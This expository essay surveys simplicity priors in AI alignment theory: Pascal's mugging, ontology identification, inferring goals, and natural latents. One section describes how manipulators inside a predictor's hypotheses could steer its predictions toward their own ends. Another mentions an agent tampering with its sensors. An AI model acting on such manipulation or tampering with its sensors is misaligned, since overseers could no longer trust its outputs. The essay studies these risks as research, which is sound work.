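Most large numbers have no such shortcut, and a typical number near 2^100 needs about 100 bits. But a universal language can express repeated exponentiation, so some numbers far larger than any in the table have very short descriptions.

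Now take a hypothesis that needs 20 bits and implies that 2^100 people exist. Its weight is 2^−20, about one in a million. To the expected number of people it contributes

2^−20 × 2^100 = 2^80,

or about 10^24. The Earth has roughly 2^33 people, so this one improbable hypothesis contributes over 100 trillion times as many. (Describing a person would really take far more than 20 bits, but a larger N makes up for any fixed number of bits.) A system that forms its beliefs first and counts afterwards, as the diamond maximiser does, would still find its total dominated by people or diamonds that almost certainly don't exist.

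### Do fewer instances count in a theory's favour?

A designer could respond by penalizing every copy, observed or not. Philosophers have debated whether that is reasonable, and they distinguish qualitative parsimony (positing few kinds of thing) from quantitative parsimony (positing few instances of each kind). David Lewis endorsed qualitative parsimony in 1973 but wrote, "I recognise no presumption whatever in favour of quantitative parsimony." A universal code comes close to his position, since it penalizes additional kinds but adds almost no penalty for extra copies.

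Nolan (1997), in *Quantitative Parsimony*, argues against Lewis using an example from the history of physics. In beta decay, a radioactive atom emits an electron, and some energy and spin seem to vanish. Wolfgang Pauli and Enrico Fermi explained the loss with one unseen particle per decay, the neutrino. Seventeen million particles per decay, each carrying a seventeen-millionth of the missing amount, would also have explained it. A rule against idle entities doesn't exclude them, because each one accounts for part of the loss. Yet physicists would have dismissed the proposal, and Nolan takes this as evidence that they valued having fewer entities for its own sake.

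A description-length code also favors one neutrino. The integer code takes 1 bit to state the number one and about 49 to state seventeen million. But the code favors numbers with short descriptions, which aren't always small. In a language with exponents, 2^100 neutrinos would take fewer bits to state than seventeen million.

Baker (2003), in *Quantitative Parsimony and Explanatory Power*, attributes the preference for one neutrino over ten to how well each theory explains the evidence. The missing spin is 1/2, so ten neutrinos sharing it equally would each have a spin of 1/20. Both theories must then explain why no experiment has ever shown a missing spin of 1/20 or 9/20. If there is one neutrino with spin 1/2, the simple explanation is that no particles with smaller spins exist. The ten-neutrino theory needs a further law that neutrinos always come in tens. Baker limits the argument to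 "additive" cases, where identical objects each contribute a share of the effect. This excludes extra planets pulling on a known planet, because planets differ in mass and their pulls can cancel.

Jansson and Tallant, in their own *Quantitative Parsimony*, find this too narrow. It doesn't cover the astronomers who explained Uranus's irregular motion by one new planet rather than several, or Amedeo Avogadro, who gave molecules of hydrogen and oxygen two atoms each when four would have fitted the same measurements. They propose comparing only theories that explain the same fact given the same background knowledge. To match the data equally well, the theory with more objects typically needs an extra claim, such as a law that the particles only ever appear in pairs. A conjunction can't be more probable than either of its parts, so the extra claim lowers the theory's probability. The argument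 assumes that the theory with more objects wasn't more probable to begin with.

The same reasoning excludes a duplicate cup, because a three-cup model needs the extra claim that the third cup stands exactly behind a real one. A model with 2^100 distant people fits the data without an extra claim, so this reasoning doesn't exclude them.

Jansson and Tallant also reject a general preference for a smaller universe. If the universe were going to collapse, such a preference would favour an early collapse because fewer neutrinos would exist by then. They quote the philosopher David Wallace, who observes that physicists don't object to a cosmological theory because of the number of galaxies in it.

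A count prior that penalizes every copy would weigh very strongly against a theory that implies a vast number of objects. Suppose a designer applies the earlier geometric prior, at one bit per object, to the number of atoms. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms, so the prior would penalize a theory that includes them all by about 10^80 bits. Nobody could collect enough evidence to overcome that, and the system would conclude that the distant galaxies were some kind of painted backdrop. A geometric prior works for cups on a table because each cup is visible to the camera.

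### Why the expected total doesn't converge

Predicting observations doesn't cause this problem. No hypothesis can give an observation a probability above 1, so longer programs, with their smaller weights, contribute less and less to a prediction. But if the designer doesn't put an upper limit on utilities, their weighted sum may not converge.

De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved that it doesn't settle under quite general conditions. An agent chooses an input k, and an unknown environment h returns a number h(k), which has utility U(h(k)). The expected utility of k is

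Σ p(f) U(f(k)),

summed over every hypothesis f about the environment. The theorem has three conditions:

- The hypotheses include every computable function that agrees with the finite data collected so far.
- Each of these functions has positive probability, and some positive computable function of its program's number, in a fixed list of all programs, never exceeds that probability. Weights of 2^(−length), as in the Solomonoff prior, satisfy this.
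- The absolute value of the utility is at least as large as some unbounded computable function.

Under these conditions, the expected utility of every untried input does not converge. A computable utility function therefore has convergent expectations if and only if it is bounded.

The proof depends on how fast the outputs of short programs can grow. Let B(j) be the largest output on input k among programs numbered up to j that halt on that input. No computable function F can stay above B. If one did, some program could compute its own number p and output F(p), so B(p) would be at least F(p).

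For each j, the program that produces B(j) can be turned into a hypothesis that reproduces all the data but gives, on new inputs, an outcome whose utility has an absolute value of at least B(j). This construction is mechanical, so there is a computable function q such that the hypothesis for each j has a probability of at least 1/q(j). B(j) is at least q(j) for infinitely many j, and for each of those, probability times utility has an absolute value of at least 1. The terms of a convergent series must approach zero, so the expected-utility series doesn't converge.

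A stronger simplicity prior doesn't help. Multiplying every description length by λ gives weights of 2^(−λ × length), which also satisfy the second condition for any fixed λ. With λ = 6, the hypothesis of 2^100 people contributes only 2^−20 to the expected count, but a slightly longer description can specify a number large enough to outweigh its penalty.

The argument also applies to a plain count of people or diamonds, if the system considers a world with N unobservable ones for every program that prints a number N. Even the integer code, which penalizes a number for its size and ignores its patterns, doesn't keep the expected count finite. It gives N a weight of 1/(2N²), so N contributes 1/(2N) to the expected count, and the sum over all N is infinite. The expected count grows very slowly, though, by about a third of an object each time the largest N considered doubles.

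In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009), de Blanc extended the theorem to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly, and whose utility depends on the whole infinite sequence of its perceptions. If that utility is unbounded above in a way that a program can verify, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined, so the agent can't rank its policies. A system that summed over only the programs it had time to examine would get an answer, but the answer could change completely whenever it examined a few more.

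De Blanc calls the assumption that utility depends on perceptions perhaps the most questionable, since people care about their families and not just about perceiving them. Without that assumption, the theorem no longer applies, but expected utility may still fail to converge, as the plain count shows. The other ways to avoid the theorem's conclusion are to use an uncomputable utility function, a smaller set of hypotheses, or a bounded utility function, which may be the simplest.

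Existing world models take the second approach, a fixed limit. The grid code for the table has only 4,096 cells, and the AXIOM agent can represent at most 32 objects, so both give probability zero to 2^100 cups. Such a limit is harmless for a table, but a system meant to reason about the whole universe would give probability zero to anything larger than its limit, and no evidence could correct that.

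### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Pascal's Muggle*, explains the decision problem that follows, which he named "Pascal's mugging" in 2007. A stranger claims to run our universe and many others as computer simulations, and offers to save 3↑↑↑↑3 people in the others for five dollars. A single arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3↑3 is 27. Two arrows mean repeated exponentiation, so 3↑↑3 is 3^(3^3), or 3^27, which is about 7.6 trillion. With three arrows, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents 7.6 trillion threes high, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is vastly larger still.

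If the stranger had offered to save only 10^100 people, we could reply that a formal description of the story, including the simulating universe and the stranger's motives, takes more than 332 bits. The story's prior probability is then below 10^−100, so the expected number of people saved is less than one. For 10^(10^100) people, this reply works only if the story takes more than 10^100 bits. But stating the larger number adds only a few symbols, so an agent that maximises expected lives saved pays the stranger.

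Large stakes alone don't create this problem. Yudkowsky points out that Nick Bostrom's version of the story, with a prize of 10^18 days of happiness, lacks the essential feature, because we can reasonably give a stranger's claim a probability below 10^−18. According to *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, Bostrom's agent gets into trouble because it names its probability before hearing the size of the promise. It gives one chance in a quadrillion that the stranger will keep any promise, and the stranger then promises 100 quadrillion in exchange for 20. The expected gain is 100 − 20 = 80. If the agent had waited, it could have named a lower probability.

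Paying the stranger could also cause the deaths of 3↑↑↑↑3 people, but Yudkowsky argues that this possibility would cancel the chance of saving them only if the two were almost exactly equally likely. The stranger's promise is at least weak evidence that paying would save people rather than kill them, and any difference in probability that isn't itself unimaginably small gets multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3. The same problem arises without a stranger, because the agent's own hypotheses already include worlds in which some trivial action affects that many people, and those worlds would determine everything it did.

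### Penalising leverage

The economist Robin Hanson suggested lowering the prior probability that one person can affect a vast number of others, because only a few people can be in a unique position to decide the fate of N people. Yudkowsky allows for ten people sharing responsibility for an outcome and ten such occasions in each person's life, which gives a randomly chosen person a chance of at most 100/N of being in that position. The expected number of lives at stake is then at most N × 100/N = 100, however large N is.

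This leverage penalty applies only to hypotheses in which the agent can affect a vast population, so it doesn't make vast populations themselves improbable. If 2^100 people exist whom the agent can't affect, they add the same amount to the expected total for every action, so they don't change which action the agent chooses.

By itself, the penalty doesn't make the sum converge. A 1/N chance of saving N people contributes one life, a 1/(N + 1) chance of saving N + 1 people contributes another, and so on without end. Yudkowsky therefore combines it with the usual complexity penalty. A hypothesis that takes K bits and puts N people in the agent's hands then contributes about

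2^(−K) × (1/N) × N = 2^(−K),

and by Kraft's inequality these terms add up to at most 1. The combined prior escapes de Blanc's theorem by violating its second condition. Short programs can produce values of N that outgrow every computable function, so no positive computable function stays below 1/N.

The complexity penalty also keeps the stranger from succeeding by asking for less money and promising a proportionally smaller benefit. Under a pure 1/N penalty, every offer is worth about one life, whatever its size, so someone who refuses to pay five dollars might still pay a penny for a five-hundredth of the benefit. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* defends the 1/N rule by claiming that it treats one $20 deal and 2,000 penny deals alike. That seems mistaken, because if each offer is worth one life, the 2,000 penny deals are worth 2,000 times as much as the single $20 deal. If the stranger's story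 takes 40 bits, the combined penalty reduces each offer to about a trillionth of a life, which isn't worth even a penny.

The main objection is that a leverage penalty seems to prevent an agent from being convinced by strong evidence. Suppose the stranger tears open the sky and displays the machine that runs the simulations. With a prior of one in 10^(10^100), the agent would need about 3 × 10^100 bits of evidence before it took the offer seriously. Eyes that deliver a million bits a second would take about 10^87 years to supply them. In Yudkowsky's second example, a physicist finds simple equations that fit all the data on dark energy but imply that our descendants could number 10^(10^100). The agent would have to reject the equations because they would give people alive today too much influence.

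The penalty is harmless at more ordinary scales. If the reachable universe could support 10^80 centuries of life, and its future depends on the roughly 10^11 people who have lived so far, the prior probability of being one of those people is about 10^−68. Overcoming that prior takes only 226 bits of evidence, and looking around a room on Earth provides more. The same reasoning answers an objection in *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, that the penalty would give humanity perhaps one chance in a trillion of being able to affect global warming. That is a penalty of 40 bits, which ordinary evidence about the climate easily outweighs.

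Yudkowsky considers a partial defence for the larger numbers. If the torn sky is a billion times more likely when the stranger is telling the truth, the probability that the stranger is telling the truth rises from 1/N to 10^9/N. The expected benefit rises to a billion lives, so the agent pays. Its behaviour then depends on the strength of the evidence and not on the number the stranger names. But it pays while still practically certain that the stranger is lying, which Yudkowsky finds suspicious. He would prefer an agent that took such evidence as a sign that its prior was wrong, though he admits he can't fully specify how this would work. He calls the whole proposal his best current idea and the problem wide open.

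### Charging for the observer's location

Another approach, UDASSA, includes in the description length the bits needed to specify which observer one is. It combines the universal distribution (the Solomonoff prior applied to everything a program can output) with the "absolute self-selection assumption", that one should regard one's present moment of experience as drawn at random from all such moments. Hal Finney's *Summary of UDASSA* proposes that the shortest programs for an observer's experience have two parts. The first generates a universe, and the second locates the observer within it.

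If a universe contains N similar observers, picking out one of them takes about log₂ N bits on average. In the 20-bit world with 2^100 people, a typical person therefore takes 20 + 100 = 120 bits and has a weight of 2^−120. All 2^100 people together have a weight of 2^−20, the same as one person alone would have, so a larger population no longer increases the total. An experience shared by a thousand of them still has a thousand times the weight of an experience that only one has.

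This resembles the combined penalty, with log₂ N bits of location in place of the factor 1/N, but only on average. A short phrase such as "the one at the controls" may be enough to pick out a person with unique influence over everyone else, and it takes the same number of bits however many people there are. The probability of being that person then wouldn't fall as 1/N, and if every life still counted equally, the expected total could diverge again.

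To guarantee convergence, the agent would also have to use the weights in its values, so that a person who takes more bits to locate matters less. This is hard to defend. Suppose a thousand identical people live in numbered rooms, and the shortest way to pick one out is by room number, written in the integer code. Room 1 takes 1 bit and room 1,000 takes about 21, so the person in room 1 would matter about a million times as much as the person in room 1,000. Also, no one can determine the shortest way to locate a person, and the answer depends on the choice of programming language.

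### Bounding utility or changing the decision rule

A bounded utility function guarantees convergence without changing any probabilities. The agent can still give the 20-bit hypothesis its weight of 2^−20, but the 2^100 people in it can't add more utility than the bound.

*Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* summarises the economist Robert Aumann's argument that utilities ought to be bounded. If they weren't, then for any chance of winning, however small, some prize would be so good that a rational person should give up a long and happy life for that chance of it, and few people think any prize is that good.

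The usual objection is about where to set the bound. If the bound is 20 billion and the stranger asks for 20, the agent refuses unless the chance that the offer is honest exceeds one in a billion. A much higher bound would leave the agent vulnerable to strangers with less plausible offers. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* objects that with a low bound, an immortal agent could reach its limit and then have no reason to do anything.

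A utility function that approaches its bound without reaching it avoids that last result, but it distorts decisions in another way, by giving too much weight to the possibility that few people exist. Let the utility of N people be 1 − 2^(−N/10^12). Suppose an agent is 99% sure that 10^14 people live elsewhere and thinks there is a 1% chance that the 10^10 people on Earth are the only ones. Saving another billion people adds about 2^100 times as much utility if Earth's people are the only ones. If a different action is better in each case, the agent will choose the one that is better if only Earth is populated, even though it thinks this is 99% likely to be false.

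The remaining option is to give up part of expected utility theory. The simplest version treats every probability below some threshold as zero. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* shows how to exploit this with a threshold of 1/20. Someone offers to pay the agent a penny whenever a twenty-sided die shows 1 to 19, if the agent pays an enormous sum whenever it shows 20. The agent treats a 20 as impossible and accepts, and on average it loses everything within twenty rolls. The same exploit works against a lower threshold if the die has more sides.

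*Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* changes the theory differently, by allowing infinite utilities. If a long and happy life has infinite utility and nothing is better, no prize can justify giving it up for a tiny chance of winning, so Aumann's argument no longer applies. This requires giving up the axiom of continuity, by which a good enough outcome becomes unattractive once its probability is low enough. Without that axiom, even a slight increase in the chance of a long and happy life outweighs every finite benefit, so a stranger who offered one wouldn't need to mention a large number to make the offer attractive.

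## Can a simplicity prior pick out the objects a goal refers to?

Every rule for weighing lives or diamonds requires a count of how many each hypothesis contains. A short, accurate model can lack this count because it doesn't represent diamonds explicitly. The designers must then find the diamonds in a model whose contents they didn't choose.

### The diamond maximiser

Ontology identification is the problem of finding which parts of a learned world model a goal's terms refer to. The standard example is the diamond maximiser, whose utility function counts carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms.

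Suppose the designers know about atoms but not about nuclei. Their program's list of atoms represents each carbon atom as a 6 followed by the atoms it bonds to, so the utility function measures diamond by counting the 6s followed by exactly four other 6s. Experiments later show that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. If the program switches to a model made of those particles, the 6s disappear and the count drops to zero, although no diamond has changed.

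Allowing only models made of atoms doesn't help because, as with the chemistry simulator, the shortest such model may contain a computer that simulates nuclear physics. The diamonds on Earth would be patterns in that computer's memory and wouldn't count as diamonds, so the program would try to make diamonds in the imaginary world outside the computer.

A person would simply redefine a carbon atom as one whose nucleus has six protons, but nobody has turned that step into a general rule. Redefining a term can also raise questions that evidence doesn't settle. For example, carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon but forms the same bonds. Whether a crystal of it counts as diamond depends on what the designers wanted.

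The same thing can happen without any new physics. A simplicity prior favours replacing separate entries for cups with one short program, as with the evenly spaced row. If the goal is defined by the number of entries, there are then no entries to count.

### Matching a description to the model

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed writing the goal as a specification, which the system matches to its model after learning it. The system first finds the program q₀ that maximises

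P(h | q) × 2^(−|q|),

where h is the history of its actions and observations and |q| is the length of program q. This is the two-part code again. The utility of a history is then

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q₀) u(h, z),

summed over the possible histories z of the model's hidden states. The specification, which might be a text, a picture or a formula, determines which parts of z the utility depends on.

Hibbard wanted to stop agents from tampering with their own sensors. In his example, the environment has three on–off variables, s, r and v, and the agent's two sensors show s and v. At each step, v takes r's old value and r takes s's old value. The new s is on if the old r and v differed and off if they matched, with a 1% chance of the reverse. The agent gets a reward of 1 whenever its guess equals r, the variable its sensors don't show.

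The sensors usually repeat a cycle of seven readings. Two on–off variables can't keep track of seven steps, so the model needs a third, and the specification matches that third variable. The agent could overwrite its own sensor readings, but Hibbard proves that it won't, because doing so would make its guesses about r less accurate.

The simplicity prior helps here by favoring the simpler model over one with a redundant fourth variable, which would predict equally well but make the specification match two hidden variables. Hibbard acknowledges that a specification may match several variables or none, in which case the agent fails or keeps learning. He expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write specifications that work.

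A specification can also match the wrong variable. Suppose the model stores n, the opposite of r, instead of r. Then n takes the opposite of s's old value, v takes the opposite of n's old value, and the two probabilities in the rule for s are swapped. This model makes the same predictions as the original, so no observation can count against it. It is longer only by two negations of 3 bits each, so the prior favours r over n by 64 to 1. An agent that ended up with n would find that it matched the specification perfectly, and would then deliberately guess wrong.

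Loose specifications inflate the count even when every object in the model is real. Suppose the designers don't know how the model will represent carbon, so they ask for things that bond to four others of the same kind. Silicon crystals have the same structure as diamond, so the count would include every computer chip. Silicon is also far more common than carbon in the Earth's crust, which would give the program a reason to make silicon crystals instead of diamonds.

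The risk of a false match grows with the number of groups of variables searched. A model with 1,000 variables has about 8 × 10^12 groups of five. If a random group fits the description with probability 2^−30, or about one in a billion, a search through all of them returns about 7,700 false matches on average. To bring that number below one, the description must be specific enough that a random group fits it with a probability of at most about 2^−43, which corresponds to 43 bits.

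Designers could instead let the system search for a rule that translates its model into a list of diamonds. That rule needs a length penalty too, since a long enough rule can contain any list.

### Finding a person's goals

Some proposals find a person in the model and infer the goal from what that person does, instead of describing the objects the goal refers to. *Finding Goals in the World Model*, a proposal from 2022, starts with a world model trained only to predict observations. One component searches the model for agents and picks out the operator, the person the system should serve. Another estimates the operator's utility function, and a third searches for actions that score well on it.

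For each candidate utility function U, the method measures how well the operator's behaviour serves it:

g(U) = −log₂ (probability that a random policy does at least as well by U).

It then gives U a weight proportional to

2^(g(U) − K(U)),

where K(U) is the length of the shortest program for U.

Soto (2022), in *Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA, distilled*, gives an example that shows why the length penalty is necessary. A shopper takes an apple, a pomegranate, a strawberry and a tomato from a basket. The goal "an apple, then a pomegranate, then a strawberry, then a tomato" fits perfectly, but "red things" is a more natural explanation. To put numbers on this, suppose each pick offers 16 kinds of food, four of them red, and naming a colour takes 4 bits:

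| Goal | g | K | g − K |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact sequence | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| Red things | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Anything but red things | 0 | 5 | −5 |

The result depends on the strength of the penalty. If the score is g − λK, the exact sequence scores highest whenever λ is below 2/3. *Finding Goals in the World Model* says the right weighting probably won't be one to one and suggests tuning it on simpler agents.

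According to the proposal, the method should also treat mistakes as imperfect pursuit of a simple goal rather than as exceptions built into a complicated one. But the simple goal's advantage can be small. Suppose the shopper makes ten picks and only the seventh isn't red. "Red things" scores about 11.0, while "red things, except on the seventh pick" scores about 11.1 minus the bits needed to say "except". The simple goal therefore scores higher by slightly less than that number of bits.

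The proposal lists several ways the method could fail. The search may turn up chess programs, thermometers or evolution, which could have higher g and simpler goals than a person, so the method needs a reliable way to recognise the operator. Nobody knows how to list the programs running inside a neural network. The utility functions also refer to the model's own hidden states, so the length of a goal depends on how the model represents the world. If the model represents the world very differently from people, the penalty may favour strange goals, so the prior does not remove the ontology problem.

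PreDCA, an earlier proposal by Vanessa Kosoy, identifies the user by cause and effect. It treats a program as running in the world if a different output from that program would have changed the world. A precursor is an agent that could have prevented the AI from existing. Soto explains that precursors include the person who switched the AI on, but also a cat that could have gnawed through the power cable and distant aliens who could have invaded. Further tests, such as how quickly an agent's actions affect the AI, are supposed to leave only the user. The AI then infers the user's goals from what the user did before the AI existed, so it can't change the evidence.

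The definition may not count the user as a precursor under a hypothesis in which the user was certain to create the AI, because there is no alternative to compare against. Kosoy suggested that such hypotheses might be too complex to matter, but nobody has calculated their description lengths.

Leake and Persson use description length to locate a computer file in QACI, a plan that gives an AI its goal in mathematical form. The file contains a question, and the goal depends on what answer a person would have given if the file had contained a different question. To find the file, the system considers pairs of programs. One program separates the state of the world into the file and everything else, and the other rebuilds the world with a different file in its place. The system gives more weight to pairs that are shorter and run faster.

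The plan requires locating four pieces of data. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to explain how to read a particular laptop's memory from the physics, and 40 more to specify a date and a range of memory. Describing the four locations separately would take 4,160 bits. Leake and Persson let the locations share one explanation, which reduces the total to 1,160 bits, much as a code for scenes defines "cup" only once.

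A location with a low description length may still be the wrong one, because an adversary could make copies of the file that are even easier to locate. The plan therefore uses only the matching states closest in time for each pair of programs. The plan is a mathematical specification and includes no experiment showing which locations would get the most weight.

### Agents and devices

A search for people or their goals has to distinguish agents from other things. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, do this by comparing explanations of a system as a device, which maps inputs to outputs, and as an agent, which pursues a goal. Newton's laws predict a stone's fall more simply than a desire to reach the ground does. For a thermostat, the two explanations are about equally simple. Describing the network that chose moves for the Go program AlphaGo as a device takes a huge list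 of weights, but describing it as an agent whose goal is to win at Go takes only a few words.

With equal prior probabilities for the two kinds, Bayes's theorem gives

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)].

Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle moving through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. As a device, the triangle chooses each move from its last move and the contents of the cell in front of it. That makes 24 possible situations and about 10^14 fixed rules. As an agent, it heads for one of the balloons but sometimes makes a bad move. The table gives the code length of each path in bits, converted from natural logarithms:

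| Path | As a device | As an agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 26 | 54 | Device |
| Turning at walls | 29 | 66 | Device |
| Straight to a balloon | 26 | 16 | Agent |
| To a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 121 | 104 | Agent |
| Towards one balloon, then another | 93 | 44 | Agent |
| 100 random moves | 204 | 208 | Device (92%) |

The fifth row uses a prior that allows the goal to change along the way. With a fixed goal, the agent description takes 133 bits and the device description is shorter. The set of possible goals also affects the result for the path that turns at walls. The agent model included only the four balloons as goals, so it could not describe the triangle as wanting to avoid walls, as people might.

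*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems (2024)* points out that these tests used only small grid worlds. The tests also started with balloons the experimenters had already identified, so they measured how well a goal explains behaviour and did not test ontology identification.

The choice of code matters here too. Orseau and colleagues note that under the Solomonoff prior, a device description can include a general program for pursuing goals, so describing an agent as a device takes at most a fixed number of extra bits, however complicated the behaviour. The speed prior, which also penalises computing time, largely prevents this. But it may make everything look like an agent, because the agent model's planning time isn't penalised. They suggest compensating, for example by doubling the penalty on the goal's length, but they don't derive the factor of two.

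### Can simplicity separate preferences from errors?

People often act against their own preferences, so inferring a goal from behaviour requires some account of their errors. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and contains all biases and mistakes. The observed behaviour is the policy π = p(R), and the paper assumes the observer knows π completely.

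Many pairs produce the same policy, including three that explain nothing:

- A planner that produces π whatever the reward is, with a reward of zero.
- A planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else.
- A planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward.

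Each of these takes only a few bits more than π. In any pair that fits, applying p to R yields π, so no pair can be much shorter than π. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the three empty pairs are within c bits of the shortest possible, where c is the most that a few simple operations, such as changing a sign, can add to a description.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" also proves that if a planner and a reward function together fit a person's behavior, reversing both gives another pair that fits and has nearly the same length. If the person is fairly good at getting R, the reversed pair describes someone who wants −R and is very bad at getting it. A system that chose the reversed pair would work against what the person wanted.

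Both proofs assume a language in which c is small. As with *The Relativity of Induction*, a contrived language could give the correct pair the shortest code word, but choosing that language requires already knowing which pair is correct.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that the correct pair is longer than the empty ones. They support this by pointing to how detailed human biases are. For instance, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a correct planner would have to include such differences.

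A published reply to the paper argues that simplicity may be enough, because the shortest way to generate human behaviour could be to compute it from real preferences and real biases. The empty pairs all contain π, so their shortest programs would also contain the correct p and R. A search that tries shorter programs first would then find the correct pair before the empty ones.

The counterargument is that the correct pair also specifies how far each action falls short of what the person wants. That takes extra bits unless a simple calculation can recover the shortfall from π, and no one has found such a calculation in centuries of study. Neither side has measured the description lengths, so this part of the dispute remains open.

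The reply is weaker against the reversed pair. It relies on the claim that the same trick would undermine simplicity everywhere, since anyone can reverse two parts of a physical theory so that the changes cancel out. But while a physicist who only wants predictions can use either version, a system that acts on R needs the correct one, because maximising −R has the opposite effect. Even if the correct pair is the shortest, it is shorter than the reversed one by only about the length of two negations, as with r and n.

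*Finding Goals in the World Model* and PreDCA avoid the reversal by assuming that people are good at getting what they want. In the basket example, "anything but red things" has a g of zero, because every random shopper meets that goal at least as well. This assumption is separate from the simplicity prior. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that any solution needs such assumptions, and that people must share some, since they often agree about what others want.

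### Hypotheses that contain manipulators

The Solomonoff prior may also give too much weight to hypotheses that contain intelligent agents. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* builds on an argument by Paul Christiano. Suppose people feed camera data into a Solomonoff predictor and rely on its predictions for an important decision. Some short programs generate other universes in which intelligent beings evolve. Those beings could work out that someone is using such a predictor, guess its data and write out a continuation. A program that simulates their universe and reads their output would predict the camera data correctly until the decision, then give whatever prediction benefited them.

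Such a program can be shorter than one that specifies our physics and the camera's location directly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that our physics takes 300 bits and locating the camera within our universe takes 400, for a total of 700. The other universe might take 250 bits, the place where its inhabitants write 50, and picking out our camera's data from everything else they might imitate 100, for a total of 400. Picking out the data takes fewer bits than locating the camera directly because the inhabitants can reason about which predictors guide important decisions.

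One response is to make the honest program shorter. A comment on the argument suggests giving the predictor its own source code and adding few or no bits to a hypothesis for using it, so that a hypothesis can locate the camera as "wherever this code is running". If locating the camera this way takes 50 bits instead of 400, the honest program takes 350 bits and the manipulators' program takes 400. But the manipulators could build real copies of the predictor on planets that resemble Earth, and the description would then match those copies too.

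Another response penalises computing time, since simulating a civilisation is slow. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* doubts that this would work, because a program could reason about the manipulators without simulating them in detail. A commenter replies that the program would still have to work out what the manipulators wrote, and asks why a simulated Earth under alien control would ever be more probable than an Earth without such control.

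The argument concerns an idealised predictor that considers every program. World models with narrow codes, such as lists of slots or coloured shapes, can't express a universe full of manipulators. But the problem is serious for proposals such as PreDCA, because a hypothesis of this kind could substitute the wrong agent for the user.

### Concepts that different models share

Another approach is to use only concepts that any good model of the same world must contain in some form. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, study two agents, Alice and Bob, whose models may contain different latent variables. A latent variable is a quantity in a model that nobody observes directly. Alice's variable Λ is a natural latent over two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂, if it meets two conditions:

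- **Mediation:** once we know Λ, X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂.
- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂.

Temperature is approximately a natural latent for two distant regions of a gas in equilibrium. We can find the temperature by measuring either region, and once we know it, the molecules in one region give almost no further information about those in the other.

Their first theorem is that any variable that satisfies mediation determines every variable that satisfies redundancy. This is because a mediating variable contains all the information that X₁ and X₂ share, and a redundant variable contains only shared information. If the conditions hold only approximately, with error ε₁ in mediation and ε₂ in redundancy, the mediating variable leaves at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about the redundant one.

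Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with two batches of 1,000 flips of a coin whose bias is unknown. The more common result in the first batch is nearly always more common in the second. The redundancy error is 0.058 bits, so knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which result was more common.

Suppose two photographs each show every cup on a table. The number of visible cups satisfies redundancy, so Alice can compute it from Bob's latent variables as long as they account for everything the photographs have in common. This holds even if Bob's model also includes a spurious cup in a closed cupboard. But the theorem gives no guarantee about a real cup in the cupboard, because neither photograph reveals it.

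The second theorem states that Alice can be certain of translating her variable from any model Bob might have if and only if her variable is a natural latent. The "only if" part follows because Bob's latent variable could be a copy of X₁ or of X₂, so X₁ and X₂ must each determine Alice's variable.

These guarantees assume that Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to the observations, divide them up in the same way, and have latent variables that satisfy mediation. Natural latents don't always exist. An exact one requires a quantity that can be calculated from either set of observations and that accounts for everything the two sets have in common. The theorems also don't connect these quantities to words such as "cup".

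Natural latents help with the reversed variable in Hibbard's example. At each step, the variable r equals what one sensor showed a step earlier and what the other will show a step later, so it is an exact natural latent. Its opposite, n, is one too, but comparing n with the sensors shows that it is reversed. Comparing a reward function with behaviour can't show that it is reversed, because a reversed reward function paired with a reversed planner produces the same behaviour as the original pair.

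Condensation, a theory by Sam Eisenstat, extends this approach to models with many latent variables. *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* explains how the theory scores a model. For each set of observations, the score adds up the information in all the latent variables that contribute to that set, then measures how far the total exceeds the information in the observations. A perfect condensation has no excess for any set.

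For example, suppose a model has to explain separate photographs of two cups. The cups' common shape takes 200 bits, each cup's colour takes 4, and the random detail in each photograph takes 50. If the model stores these separately, explaining one photograph takes 200 + 4 + 50 = 254 bits. If it stores everything in a single variable, explaining one photograph takes all 200 + 2 × 4 + 2 × 50 = 308 bits. A single program for the whole scene therefore does badly here, although it had the shortest description under modular induction.

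Eisenstat proved a form of agreement between perfect condensations. A latent variable and all the broader ones above it, such as a cup's colour and the common shape, together determine the corresponding variables in any other perfect condensation. A further theorem gives weaker bounds for approximate condensations. Agreement on a single natural latent is a special case.

Perfect condensation requires every observation to reveal all the latent variables that contribute to it, so a photograph that hides a cup's handle would break the condition. *Condensation and relevance* points out that the theory, like natural latents, assumes that the agents' observations correspond. The theory also merges latent variables that contribute to exactly the same observations. If two cups appear together in every photograph, and each photograph counts as one observation, the theory puts both cups in one variable.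 Dividing the photographs into smaller patches would separate the cups.

*Research directions in condensation* (2026) describes gaps in the theory. One version has strong guarantees of agreement but no clear connection to compression, and its examples, such as sums of biased dice rolls, are artificial. The guarantees are also hard to apply when an object and one of its parts are similar in size. The model should be able to recover a tree's overall shape from a picture without relying on any one branch, but a large branch is a substantial part of that shape. A cup and its handle are likely to cause the same difficulty.
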